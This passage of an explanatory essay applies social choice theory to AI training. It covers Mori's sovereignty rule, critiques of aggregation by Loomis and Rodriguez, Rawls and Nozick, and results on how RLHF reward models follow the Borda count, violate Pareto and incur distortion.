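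- Individual sovereignty: if two gambles differ only in what may happen to person i, society ranks them as i does. Notation: for every i and all gambles P and Q with P₋ᵢ = Q₋ᵢ, P R Q if and only if P Rᵢ Q, where P₋ᵢ gives the probabilities of the outcomes for everyone except i.

Mori proves that if society's preferences over gambles also satisfy expected utility theory, sovereignty requires it to maximise a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts alone. Preferences about other people can affect only the weights. In the case with two copies, the self-regarding parts are one point for Prude if he doesn't read and one point for Lewd if he does. Whatever the positive weights, the best outcome is that only Lewd reads, which gives both men their point, and the worst is that only Prude reads, which gives neither man his. Adding up all their points swaps the best and worst outcomes, with four points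 if only Prude reads and two if only Lewd reads.

Mori accepts that this violates weak Pareto. He also describes a drawback of keeping it, shown by Eden and Piacquadio (2026). If social welfare has to increase with each person's full utility, the social ranking depends almost entirely on people's preferences about others and hardly at all on what they want for themselves.

Mori suggests basing the weights on the comparisons that people already make when they help others at their own expense. If Ann counts her own interests eight times as heavily as Bob's, and Bob counts Ann's half as heavily as his own, society takes the geometric mean of 8 and ½ and counts Ann's twice as heavily as Bob's. The method requires each person to want for others what they want for themselves, so it doesn't cover Prude and Lewd.

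Preferences can't always be separated into two parts. Ann has no preference about her own shirt until she knows what Bob is wearing, and Mori points out that a pupil's ranking of schools may depend on who else will attend them. The filter also removes preferences that many people would want to keep. In one of Mori's examples, a wealthy person supports higher taxes on people like himself because he cares about fairness. That concern might affect the weights, but society would otherwise ignore it, as it ignores Prude's distaste for Lewd's reading, and would count only the consumption he loses.

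## The charge that aggregation is violent

Mori's rule ignores a wealthy person's concern for fairness, and every other rule for combining preferences ignores something about people. Steven Loomis and Jacob Rodriguez, two American economists, argue that these omissions do people a kind of violence. They direct this charge at Sen, although he has spent much of his career arguing that economists leave out too much.

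Loomis and Rodriguez (2009), in *The Violence of Aggregation*, use the word "violence" only once outside their title and don't define it. They mean harm to a person's standing and freedom rather than physical force. His standing is harmed when society treats him as material for its own plans, and his freedom is harmed when fewer of his choices are really his own.

### The division of information

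Loomis and Rodriguez distinguish particular information from universal information. Particular information, such as feelings, moral principles and acts of will, is irregular, hard to measure and tied to one person or place. Universal information is constant, measurable and common to many cases. They call the gradual replacement of particular information by universal information the "division of information".

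Cost drives this process. A village teacher can judge each pupil from years of acquaintance, but a ministry comparing ten thousand schools will use exam results, because they are cheap to collect and mean roughly the same everywhere. The teacher's knowledge is still true, but it no longer affects the decision. Loomis and Rodriguez think this happens each time an institution or a market grows. People adopt more general rules, and the old rules, which once seemed universal, start to look like local peculiarities. People then underestimate the drawbacks of growth, because nobody counts the narrowing of individual choice among them.

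Sen wants to bring more information into social choice by comparing how well off people are and by encouraging public discussion of what matters in a life. Loomis and Rodriguez reply that both methods narrow the information. They seem to reason that we can compare Ann's life with Bob's only in terms that fit both lives, and that a discussion can reach agreement only by setting aside what matters to only one person.

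On their reading, Sen takes society as his basic unit and considers a person only as a member of some class, such as the poor or the ill. Freedom then becomes something society provides, through schools, health care and other opportunities, so those in power can decide which freedoms to respect, until people act "by permission only".

### Whether more information brings the impossibility back

Loomis and Rodriguez also claim that truly broadening the information available to social choice would only confirm Arrow's theorem. They give no proof, and if "broadening" has its usual meaning in social choice theory, the claim is false.

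In Sen's framework, a rule must give the same ranking after every permitted change of scale. More information means fewer permitted changes, so the rule has fewer tests to pass. The worst-off rule passes when we can compare only levels of welfare. If we can also compare gains, it still passes, because every change that remains was permitted before. The sum of utilities now passes too. Extra information therefore can't create an impossibility, though it may not remove one.

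Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't remove Arrow's impossibility unless we can also make comparisons between people. This limit comes close to what Loomis and Rodriguez may have in mind. Suppose the state wants to dam a river and flood a valley. We learn that Ann's family has farmed in the valley for two centuries, and that Bob, who lives downstream, has lost a child to a flood that the dam would have prevented. Unless we can compare Ann's claim with Bob's, we still can't rank the options without simply favouring Ann or Bob.

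Loomis and Rodriguez are right that true broadening doesn't help if it means collecting facts that are unique to each person and have no common measure. Sen showed this for utilities in 1970. The information that removes Arrow's impossibility relates people to one another, so we have to express it in common terms. This is a real drawback of Sen's solution, but we can compare Ann with Bob without ignoring the farm.

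They may instead mean that a rule should handle more varied preferences, since they accuse Sen of assuming away "wholly opposed ends and values". More variety can bring an impossibility back when a rule uses only rankings. For example, majority voting works when preferences are single-peaked but can fail otherwise. But rules that compare welfare already work for any utilities people might have. If Ann gains 10 from keeping the valley dry and Bob gains 12 from the dam, the sum rule ranks the options even if the two never agree.

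### Every rule loses information

With three people and three options, there are 2,197 possible profiles but only 13 possible social rankings, so any rule must assign each ranking to 169 profiles on average. With ten people, the average is more than ten billion. Loomis and Rodriguez are right that combining preferences discards information and that the loss grows with the number of people.

But the amount of information lost can't be what makes aggregation wrong. Suppose a dictatorship copies person 1's ranking, and society ranks the options ABC. Then person 1 must rank them ABC, but each of the other two may have any of the 13 rankings, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 possible profiles. If all profiles are equally likely, no rule leaves fewer on average, so by this measure a dictatorship would be the least violent way to make a social choice.

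Loomis and Rodriguez could answer that what matters is which facts a rule loses, since a dictatorship loses everything about everyone except the dictator. That argument is better, but it no longer counts against aggregation in general. It requires saying which facts about people a decision must take into account, which is the subject of much of Sen's work. Incomes alone don't show that a patient needs dialysis, and utilities alone don't show the deprivation of people who have learned to want little. Sen adds that voting gives no direct weight to people who don't vote, and that low turnout leaves large groups, such as African Americans, with too little representation in national politics. A comparison of living conditions can include nonvoters.

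Sen compares his approach with the methods it would replace, while Loomis and Rodriguez compare it with everything there is to know about a person. Every method fails by that standard, including the market, and they do say that the growth of markets, like political growth, takes a toll on individuals.

### What Sen says about freedom

Loomis and Rodriguez say that Sen rejects the idea that a person "exists for his own sake". They don't quote him saying this, though a footnote cites his use of a remark by Adam Smith about the individual and society.

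In an address printed in The New York Review of Books, Sen describes individual freedom both as a central value in judging any society and as a product of social arrangements. He recalls that when he was about eight, a Muslim labourer named Kader Mian came through his family's gate in Dhaka with a knife wound in his back. Kader Mian's wife had told him to keep out of hostile areas during the riots between Hindus and Muslims, but the family had nothing to eat, so he had gone there to work. He died in hospital. Sen says the tragedy was much more terrible because a person had killed him, rather than age or disease, but Kader Mian had already lost the freedom to stay at home because he was poor.

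Loomis and Rodriguez also accuse Sen of ignoring the "arrogance of power". In the same address, Sen points out that the British authorities in Bengal didn't start large-scale relief until the famine of 1943 had lasted nearly six months. He adds that the Chinese government kept its disastrous policies for three years during a famine that killed between 23 and 30 million people. No opposition party or free newspaper threatened the government. Sen supports public criticism partly because he doesn't trust governments to act without it.

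Their article takes Sen's remark that freedom is "an irreducibly plural concept" as an invitation to think of freedom as a collective achievement. But freedom can be plural because it has several aspects, without belonging to many people at once. In his Nobel lecture, Sen names two: the opportunity to achieve what we would choose in our private lives, and being in charge of the choice ourselves. He also says that a person's claim over his private life does not depend on how strongly other people feel about it. On this view, neighbours have no say over what Prude reads, however many they are and however much they care.

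The article ends by suggesting that, if Sen is right, someone who resists the direction of society must be irrational. But Sen (2002), in *Rationality and Freedom*, describes rationality as subjecting one's values and choices to critical scrutiny, which people can do whether or not they go along with society.

Sen does not expect all interests to end in harmony either. A 2003 review of the book in The New York Review of Books describes his use of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because neither was better than the other. Sen says the ass should have eaten either one, since a choice is rational as long as no available option is better. This advice is useful mainly when people lack a complete ranking, which suggests that Sen does not expect them to agree on one.

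Loomis and Rodriguez also say that Sen relies on economic growth to extend liberty. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (2000) says that the link between wealth and the ability to live as we would like may be weak and depends on other circumstances.

They are right that Sen gives liberty no absolute priority. He thinks that personal liberty and the satisfaction of shared desires must each limit the other, and that people's own political values should help decide where. They are also right to ask who decides what counts as a minimally acceptable life. Rasmussen and Den Uyl make a related criticism of Sen's later book *The Idea of Justice*. They think he confuses impartiality with ethical objectivity, since a discussion can be fair to everyone taking part and still reach the wrong answer.

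The remaining disagreement is about the word "freedom". If Ann can't walk in the park because she is disabled, Sen says she lacks a freedom, though nobody has interfered with her. Loomis and Rodriguez would say she lacks only the means to use it. Taxing Bob to buy her a wheelchair therefore increases Ann's freedom on Sen's account, but only reduces Bob's on theirs. The disagreement is serious, but it would exist even if nobody combined preferences.

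### Rawls and the distinction between persons

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Loomis and Rodriguez or taken up their phrase. Rawls had already made a more precise objection to adding up people's welfare.

In *Classical Utilitarianism*, an excerpt from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person can often sensibly accept a loss for a larger gain. If an operation costs Ann 5 units of welfare now and brings her 8 later, she gains 3 overall. Utilitarians reason about society in the same way, as if an impartial spectator felt everyone's pleasures and pains as his own. But if the operation costs Ann 5 and brings Bob 8, Ann is worse off, and Bob's gain does not compensate her.

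Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divide utilitarianism into three ideas, according to *Human Welfare* in the London Review of Books. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, judge consequences by people's welfare, and simply add that welfare up. Rawls objects to the adding up, so his objection applies to both the sum of utilities and Harsanyi's weighted sum. It also applies to majority voting and the Borda count, which add up votes or points and can let many slight preferences defeat one person's desperate need. It does not apply to the worst-off rule, which never combines one person's gains with another's.

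Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, argues that Rawls was concerned with more than unequal outcomes. On this interpretation, utilitarians treat people as containers for an imaginary administrator to fill with satisfactions, whereas ordinary morality gives each person a right to ask for reasons he can accept from his own point of view. Even a rule that favours the worst-off is then open to objection if officials don't justify it to those who lose by it. Loomis and Rodriguez make a similar complaint when they say that Sen reduces people to "raw material". But Sen's answer is the public discussion they distrust, in which people can ask for reasons and reject bad ones.

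### Whether numbers should count

Suppose a doctor can spare either five patients moderate pain or one patient severe pain. Stafforini's page *fairness* quotes a defender of aggregation who uses this example and finds Rawls's objection hard to understand. A doctor who adds up the pain knows that she has six different patients, and she counts each one's pain in full. If she refused to add, it would make no difference to her whether five people were in moderate pain or only one.

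This is a good answer to the charge that she has mistaken six people for one, but it doesn't show that adding is the right way to respect them. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, observes that after fifty years of debate, each side still claims that only its theory treats people as equals. He argues that both are wrong, because "each counts for one" doesn't settle whether more people count for more.

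A rule can treat everyone alike without making numbers count. Majority voting treats everyone alike and makes numbers count. The other rule discussed earlier, which ranks one option above another only if everyone prefers it and otherwise declares a tie, also treats everyone alike. But if one person prefers x and one prefers y, adding a second supporter of x leaves the tie in place.

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have argued that if we can save either of two people, their claims balance, so a third person on one side should tip the balance. Muñoz points out that this argument relies on positive responsiveness, which is also one of the conditions Maskin uses to derive the Borda count. Positive responsiveness may be reasonable, but it requires more than equality.

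The boundary between persons also may not explain what troubles people about adding up harms and benefits. If someone who will live for a trillion years could get rid of a faint daily itch by undergoing a week of torture, the torture might be worth it once we add up all the itching. Many people would find this nearly as hard to accept as torturing one person to relieve a trillion others, even though the same person suffers and benefits.

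Some philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, would add up people's claims only when they are similar in strength. Suppose losing a hand is similar enough to death, and breaking a finger similar enough to losing a hand, but breaking a finger is not similar enough to death. We might then save a thousand hands rather than one life, and a million fingers rather than a thousand hands, but one life rather than a million fingers. These choices form a cycle, like Condorcet's. We can avoid it by letting the choice between two groups depend on whom else we could help, but that gives up something close to Arrow's independence condition.

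### Using one person for another's benefit

Nozick's objection applies to more rules than Rawls's. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argues that there is no social entity that accepts a sacrifice for its own greater good. There are only individual people, and when we use one of them to benefit others, we use him and the others benefit. The 2003 review in The New York Review of Books groups Nozick with Buchanan among the critics who rejected the idea of a social choice.

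Suppose that taking one of Bob's kidneys by force would save Ann's life. Under the sum rule, this is justified if Ann gains more than Bob loses. It is also justified under the worst-off rule, as long as Bob with one kidney is better off than Ann would be without the transplant. The worst-off rule doesn't involve adding gains and losses, but following it still makes Bob worse off for Ann's sake.

| Rule | Combines different people's gains | Can favour an option that makes somebody worse off |
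| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of utilities | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | Yes, as points | Yes |
| Majority voting | Yes, as votes | Yes |
| Worst-off rule | No | Yes |
| Dictatorship | No | Yes |
| Pareto comparison | No | No |

A defender of aggregation can reply that a ranking harms nobody until someone acts on it. We can believe that the world would be better if Ann had the kidney and still believe that nobody may take it from Bob. This reply supports Sen's use of social rankings to assess poverty or inequality, but it doesn't justify a government that treats an option's top rank as sufficient reason to use force.

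Another reply is that refusing to make anyone worse off can be unjust. Freeing slaves without compensating their owner makes him worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Nozick can answer that the owner never had a right to the slaves, but then his objection depends on a theory of what each person is entitled to. Someone who thinks Ann has a claim to part of Bob's income, but not to his kidney, can object to the transplant and still support the tax that pays for her wheelchair.

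## How AI training combines many people's preferences

AI developers ask many people which of a chatbot's answers they prefer, combine the replies into one set of scores, and train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. These scores are a social ranking of the answers. When people disagree, the scores depend on the rule used to combine their preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it as a voting rule.

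The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its standard form:

1. People known as annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
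3. The developer trains the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

- In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers x to y depends only on the gap between their scores. Notation: P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

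Equal scores predict an even split. If x scores 1 point higher, it is predicted to win 73 per cent of the time. The developer sets the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

This model assumes that one set of scores applies to everybody. If 60 per cent of people choose x and 40 per cent choose y, it treats the 40 per cent as having misjudged a quality that everyone is trying to measure. That is reasonable when people are judging which summary is more accurate, but not when they want different things.

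### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. The Borda count here is an answer's average win rate against the others, which gives the same order as Borda's points. Their theorem assumes that:

- the developer has unlimited comparisons, between pairs drawn uniformly at random;
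- each answer can receive any score, whatever scores the others have;
- the fit includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

The proof is short without the penalty. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score improves the fit, which is true only when the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so it must also have a higher actual average win rate.

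Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers ABC and 40 per cent rank them BCA.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. The scores predict that only 42 per cent do. They also predict that 78 per cent prefer A to C, when the actual figure is 60 per cent. These two errors cancel out in A's average win rate.

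If we remove C from the comparisons, A wins by 60 to 40. The scores violate independence even if C stays on the list. Suppose the 40 per cent keep B first but move C to last place (BAC). A's average rises to 0.8 and B's stays at 0.7, so A overtakes B even though nobody has changed their preference between the two.

C could easily be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, since both groups rank it just below B. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's answers to one prompt often include many near-duplicates. Adding the paraphrase puts B ahead of A if people choose B over the paraphrase more than 80 per cent of the time. Maskin's argument that options ranked between two others indicate strength of preference is weak here, because the number of paraphrases depends mostly on how the developer sampled the answers.

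Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the scores. This changes the rule to one that ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, even though the step looks like removing noise from the data. A beats both B and C, so the winner changes to A.

Training can then exaggerate the result. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k × score), where a larger k means a weaker penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour. If the three answers start equally likely and k is 1, the chatbot gives B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. If k is 5, it gives B 82 per cent and A 18 per cent.

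Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators, like voters in a Borda election, can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who favour A claim to prefer C to B, the averages become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A wins.

### What pooled comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps pupils apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose that including this information lowers utility by one unit for each of the well-off 80 per cent and raises it by ten for each of the others. Average utility rises by 1.2 units, but users prefer answers without the information in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the developer trains the chatbot to leave it out.

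Better fitting can't solve this in general. A method that always turns the same comparisons into the same scores provably can't rank answers by average utility in every case, even with unlimited comparisons, because a choice between two answers doesn't reveal how strongly the person prefers one to the other.

Pooling can also mix different standards of judgment. In one well-known dataset, annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

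| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which standard an annotator had used. The researchers instead estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end of that range. One version of this method reduced the 25.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent, with 66.2 per cent agreement about helpfulness. These figures come from reward models trained in 2023, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how often current chatbots fail.

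### Arrow's conditions applied to a reward model

RLHF is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it violates at least one of his conditions.

| Condition | Does a fitted reward model meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Unrestricted domain | Yes, if each answer can have any score |
| Social ordering | Yes, because scores are numbers |
| Weak Pareto | Yes, if each answer can have any score, but not always otherwise |
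| Independence | No |
| Non-dictatorship | Yes, if several annotators contribute equally |

The model produces an ordering even when majority preferences form a cycle. If the annotators split equally among the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, all three answers tie, as they do under points voting. Training then favors none of the three, so the chatbot keeps giving each answer as often as it did before.

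The comparisons don't record who made them, so no annotator counts for more because of who they are. But the developer chooses the annotators, and Arrow's conditions don't cover that choice. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, reports that OpenAI used only annotators who agreed with its researchers' preferences, and that about half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

### Whether universal alignment is impossible

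Mishra argues that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He takes Arrow's theorem to mean that developers can't use a unique voting rule to train a system while treating every annotator equally. He also concludes from Sen's liberal paradox that a democratic method can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person. He recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users.

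Mishra's conclusion from Arrow's theorem is too strong. The Borda count and majority voting both treat all annotators equally, though each violates another of Arrow's conditions. His case for publishing the rule doesn't depend on the theorem. In the example of 60 and 40 per cent, two reasonable rules lead to different answers, so users have an interest in knowing which rule the developer applied.

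Mishra's argument from Sen uses three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). Person A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B's preference decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, and says the result is inconsistent. But the ranking 2, 3, 1 follows B on both pairs, and it also respects the only preference A and B share, which is for 3 over 1.

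To repair the example, we can let A decide between 1 and 3, let B decide between 2 and 3, and suppose that B ranks the statements 1, 2, 3. Society must then put 3 above 1, 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, which is a cycle. Sen's theorem is correct, but minimal liberty is a plausible requirement only for private matters, and what one chatbot tells millions of people about a political party is not a private matter for any of them.

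Sen's theorem still supports Mishra's conclusion if a chatbot needs only an answer, rather than the complete ranking Arrow required, because Mishra states the theorem as a condition on choices. We may not choose an option if everyone prefers another, or if the person entitled to decide between them does. When Prude and Lewd choose who reads the book, these requirements exclude all three options. RLHF also uses more of the ranking than the top answer, because the penalty in the third step may keep the chatbot from often giving that answer.

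A chatbot can also choose at random, which most already do to some extent. Suppose it faces the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB and gives each answer a third of the time. If we compare its answers with those of any other policy, people prefer the other policy's answer at most half the time. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains chatbots towards mixtures with this property. When 60 per cent of people rank the answers ABC and 40 per cent rank them BCA, a chatbot trained this way gives A every time, whether or not C is an option. But randomising doesn't avoid Sen's theorem either, because a lottery over the three options for the book must sometimes pick one that Sen's conditions exclude.

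The best reply is to give different users different answers, as Mishra himself partly recommends. Each user can then decide what their own assistant tells them. This arrangement can violate weak Pareto, since two users with meddlesome preferences might both prefer to control each other's assistants instead of their own, but many liberals would accept that violation.

Personalisation is less useful when one user's answers affect other people. If someone asks for help with a cyberattack, their own preferences can't settle what the assistant should do. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation may narrow what users read and reinforce the views they already hold. Personalisation also has to work from only a few comparisons per person.

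### When everyone agrees and the scores don't

Real reward models can't give every answer an independent score, because they must also score answers that nobody has compared. They turn each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and calculate the score from those. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features and training sets the weights. It finds that such a model can violate weak Pareto.

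The following example uses their construction with three annotators. Two give each feature a weight of 1. The third gives the first feature a weight of −1 and ignores the second.

| Answer | Features | First two annotators | Third annotator | Fitted score (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2 and 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.9 |
| b | 1 and 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

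The full example also includes near-copies of a and b, each with 0.01 less of the first feature. All three annotators prefer c′ to c, but the reward model scores c higher.

This happens because most of the comparisons are between answers that differ a lot. The scores that best fit those comparisons are evenly spaced, as are the values of the first feature, so the best weights are about 0.47 on the first feature and almost zero on the second. c′ has slightly less of the first feature than c, so it gets a lower score. The unanimous comparison between c′ and c hardly affects the fit because their features are nearly the same.

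Ge and colleagues prove that the failure also occurs with loss functions other than Bradley-Terry's. A loss function ℓ sets the penalty for each comparison based on the rejected answer's score minus the chosen answer's score. If ℓ is below ℓ(0) somewhere, and is either convex and never decreasing or strictly convex, then fitting a weighted sum of features with ℓ violates weak Pareto for some sets of answers and annotators.

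It also violates pairwise majority consistency.

- Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow the majority's preference on every pair whenever those preferences form a ranking that the model can express.

Two of the three annotators rank c′ above c, and the model could represent their whole ranking but doesn't. The 60 and 40 per cent example also violates this condition, even though each answer in it can have any score. Majorities there prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but B gets the highest score.

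Penalising a model only when it disagrees with the majority restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that relies only on which side has the majority and must produce a weighted sum of features violates weak Pareto in some cases. They construct a different rule that meets both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates both conditions less often than the standard Bradley-Terry fit on synthetic and real data.

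More complicated scores don't guarantee agreement with a unanimous preference either. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) consider scores that are polynomials in the features. For any fixed limit on the degree, they construct a case with two features and three annotators in which the best fit violates both conditions. The case needs four answers for degree 1 and eight for degree 2. They prove a similar Pareto failure for neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the weights.

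A polynomial model of high enough degree can handle any one of these examples, because it can give each answer its own score, but it will fail on some new example. The theorems show that failures are always possible but don't measure how often they occur. The failure in the example above is also slight, because c and c′ are nearly the same answer.

Thousands of annotators rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a developer uses them to guide comparisons between answers. A violation could then mean that an answer scores higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

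They also found that the Pareto condition holds in an idealised case where, roughly, the differences between the compared answers point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length. Majority consistency can still fail in this case. The Pareto result suggests that developers could reduce Pareto violations by choosing more carefully which pairs to show people, though no real dataset is so evenly spread.

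### Finer distinctions expose cycles

The features also determine which disagreements the reward model has to reconcile. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) measure how far a reward model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones and divide the shortfall into two parts.

- Embedding loss is the part that arises because the features treat different answers as the same.
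- Agreement cost is the part that arises because no scores fit the remaining comparisons. Notation: L(r) − L* = embedding loss + agreement cost, where L(r) is the average loss with scores r and L* is the lowest average loss that any predictions could achieve.

In their example, people prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. If the only feature is one that the first and third answers share, the model must give them the same score. If the features distinguish all three, the model can give them different scores, but no set of scores fits all three preferences. Odds of two to one require a gap of log 2 between two answers' scores. Three such gaps would add up to 3 log 2, but the gaps around any cycle must add up to zero.

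Using two features instead of one reveals the cycle but doesn't resolve it. The best score is the same in both cases, as is the total shortfall of about 0.038. The shortfall is entirely embedding loss with one feature and entirely agreement cost with two.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shortfall, provided that the scores don't predict more lopsided choices than the comparisons support.

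- For any margin δ between 0 and ½, L(r) − L* ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P. Here e is the average squared error in win rates caused by merging answers, and ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). P is the probability that three randomly drawn answers form a cycle in which each wins by at least δ, with less weight on cycles that include a very one-sided comparison.

Making the features finer never increases e and never decreases a lower bound on the cycle term. Dong and colleagues conclude that both the coarsest and the finest features can be a poor choice. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, an intermediate number of features often gave the smallest shortfall.

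Their theorem alone doesn't imply that finer features make the best possible fit worse. If the finer features include all the information in the coarser ones, every set of scores that was possible before is still possible. The total shortfall therefore can't rise with unlimited data and perfect fitting. If it rises in practice, limited data or imperfect training must be part of the cause.

### How much average utility can be lost

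Comparisons can't always identify the answer with the highest average utility, but a method that uses them may still come close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far such a method can fall short.

- The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case.

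A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone with utilities u(x) and u(y) picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 5, a person who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99 per cent of the time, but a person who values x only 0.2 more than y picks it 73 per cent of the time.

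The bounds depend on the quantity D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is close to β/2 when β is large.

| Method, with no penalty for changing the chatbot | Bound on distortion | If β = 5 | If β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, with one comparison per person and many answers | At least D | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| NLHF | At most D | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| RLHF | At most D² | 6.4 | 25.0 |

For large β, RLHF's distortion is also at least about β, or roughly twice that of NLHF.

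An example shows why no method can do better than D. Let β be 5, and suppose a fifth of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining four-fifths value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The larger group only weakly prefers the other answers, so its members often pick a anyway, and a wins about half its comparisons. The other answers also win half of theirs. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish a from the other answers, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

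When the training penalty limits how far the chatbot may change, NLHF keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. If annotators almost always compare a and b with c and almost never with each other, b gets a slightly higher score than a, because its few supporters reliably choose it over c. If the chatbot hardly ever gave c before training and the penalty keeps it close to its earlier behavior, RLHF makes it give b, although a has 500 times the average utility of b.

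This case requires annotators to compare answers very different from those the chatbot tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers match the chatbot's usual ones. They find that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed β, if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. They see a similar risk in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

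These bounds are much better than the classical ones. When people always pick the answer they prefer, however slightly, the Borda count has infinite distortion. If people who hardly care instead split almost evenly, the win rates carry some information about strength of preference. But the calculation also assumes that β is the same for everyone, which amounts to comparing utilities between people. If Ann chooses less carefully than Bob, the method will underestimate the strength of her preferences relative to his.

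Asking each person for more than one comparison can also help. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per person, a population where everybody is indifferent looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions about how features relate to preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of people there are and how common each kind is. The developer could then estimate how an answer affects each kind of person, and choose whether to maximise total utility or give priority to the worst off.

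## Rules proposed for AI systems with many principals

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. A family's shopping assistant has a few principals, and a public chatbot has millions. When principals' rankings conflict, any rule that combines the rankings without a dictator must violate another of Arrow's conditions or use information that the rankings don't contain.

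### Lotteries

A chatbot that chooses its answers at random uses a lottery that gives each answer a probability. A lottery doesn't have to rank the answers, so it need not satisfy the social ordering condition.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) aims for a maximal lottery, a kind that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984.

- A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats more than half the time. Notation: p is maximal if, for every option y, the sum of p(x) × P(x, y) over all options x is at least ½. Here P(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y, and P(y, y) = ½.

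If one option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. If no option does so because majority preferences form a cycle, it randomizes among options, sometimes in a strange way.

| Ranking | Share at first | Share later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | 40% | 40% |
| BCA | 30% | 30% |
| CAB | 20% | 30% |
| CBA | 10% | 0% |

Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery picks A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Then 10 per cent of voters switch from ranking B above A to ranking A above B, so A beats B by 70 to 30. A has become more popular, but its probability falls from 50 to 40 per cent, while C's rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The lottery now needs a higher probability of C, the only option that beats A, to avoid losing to a rule that always picks A.

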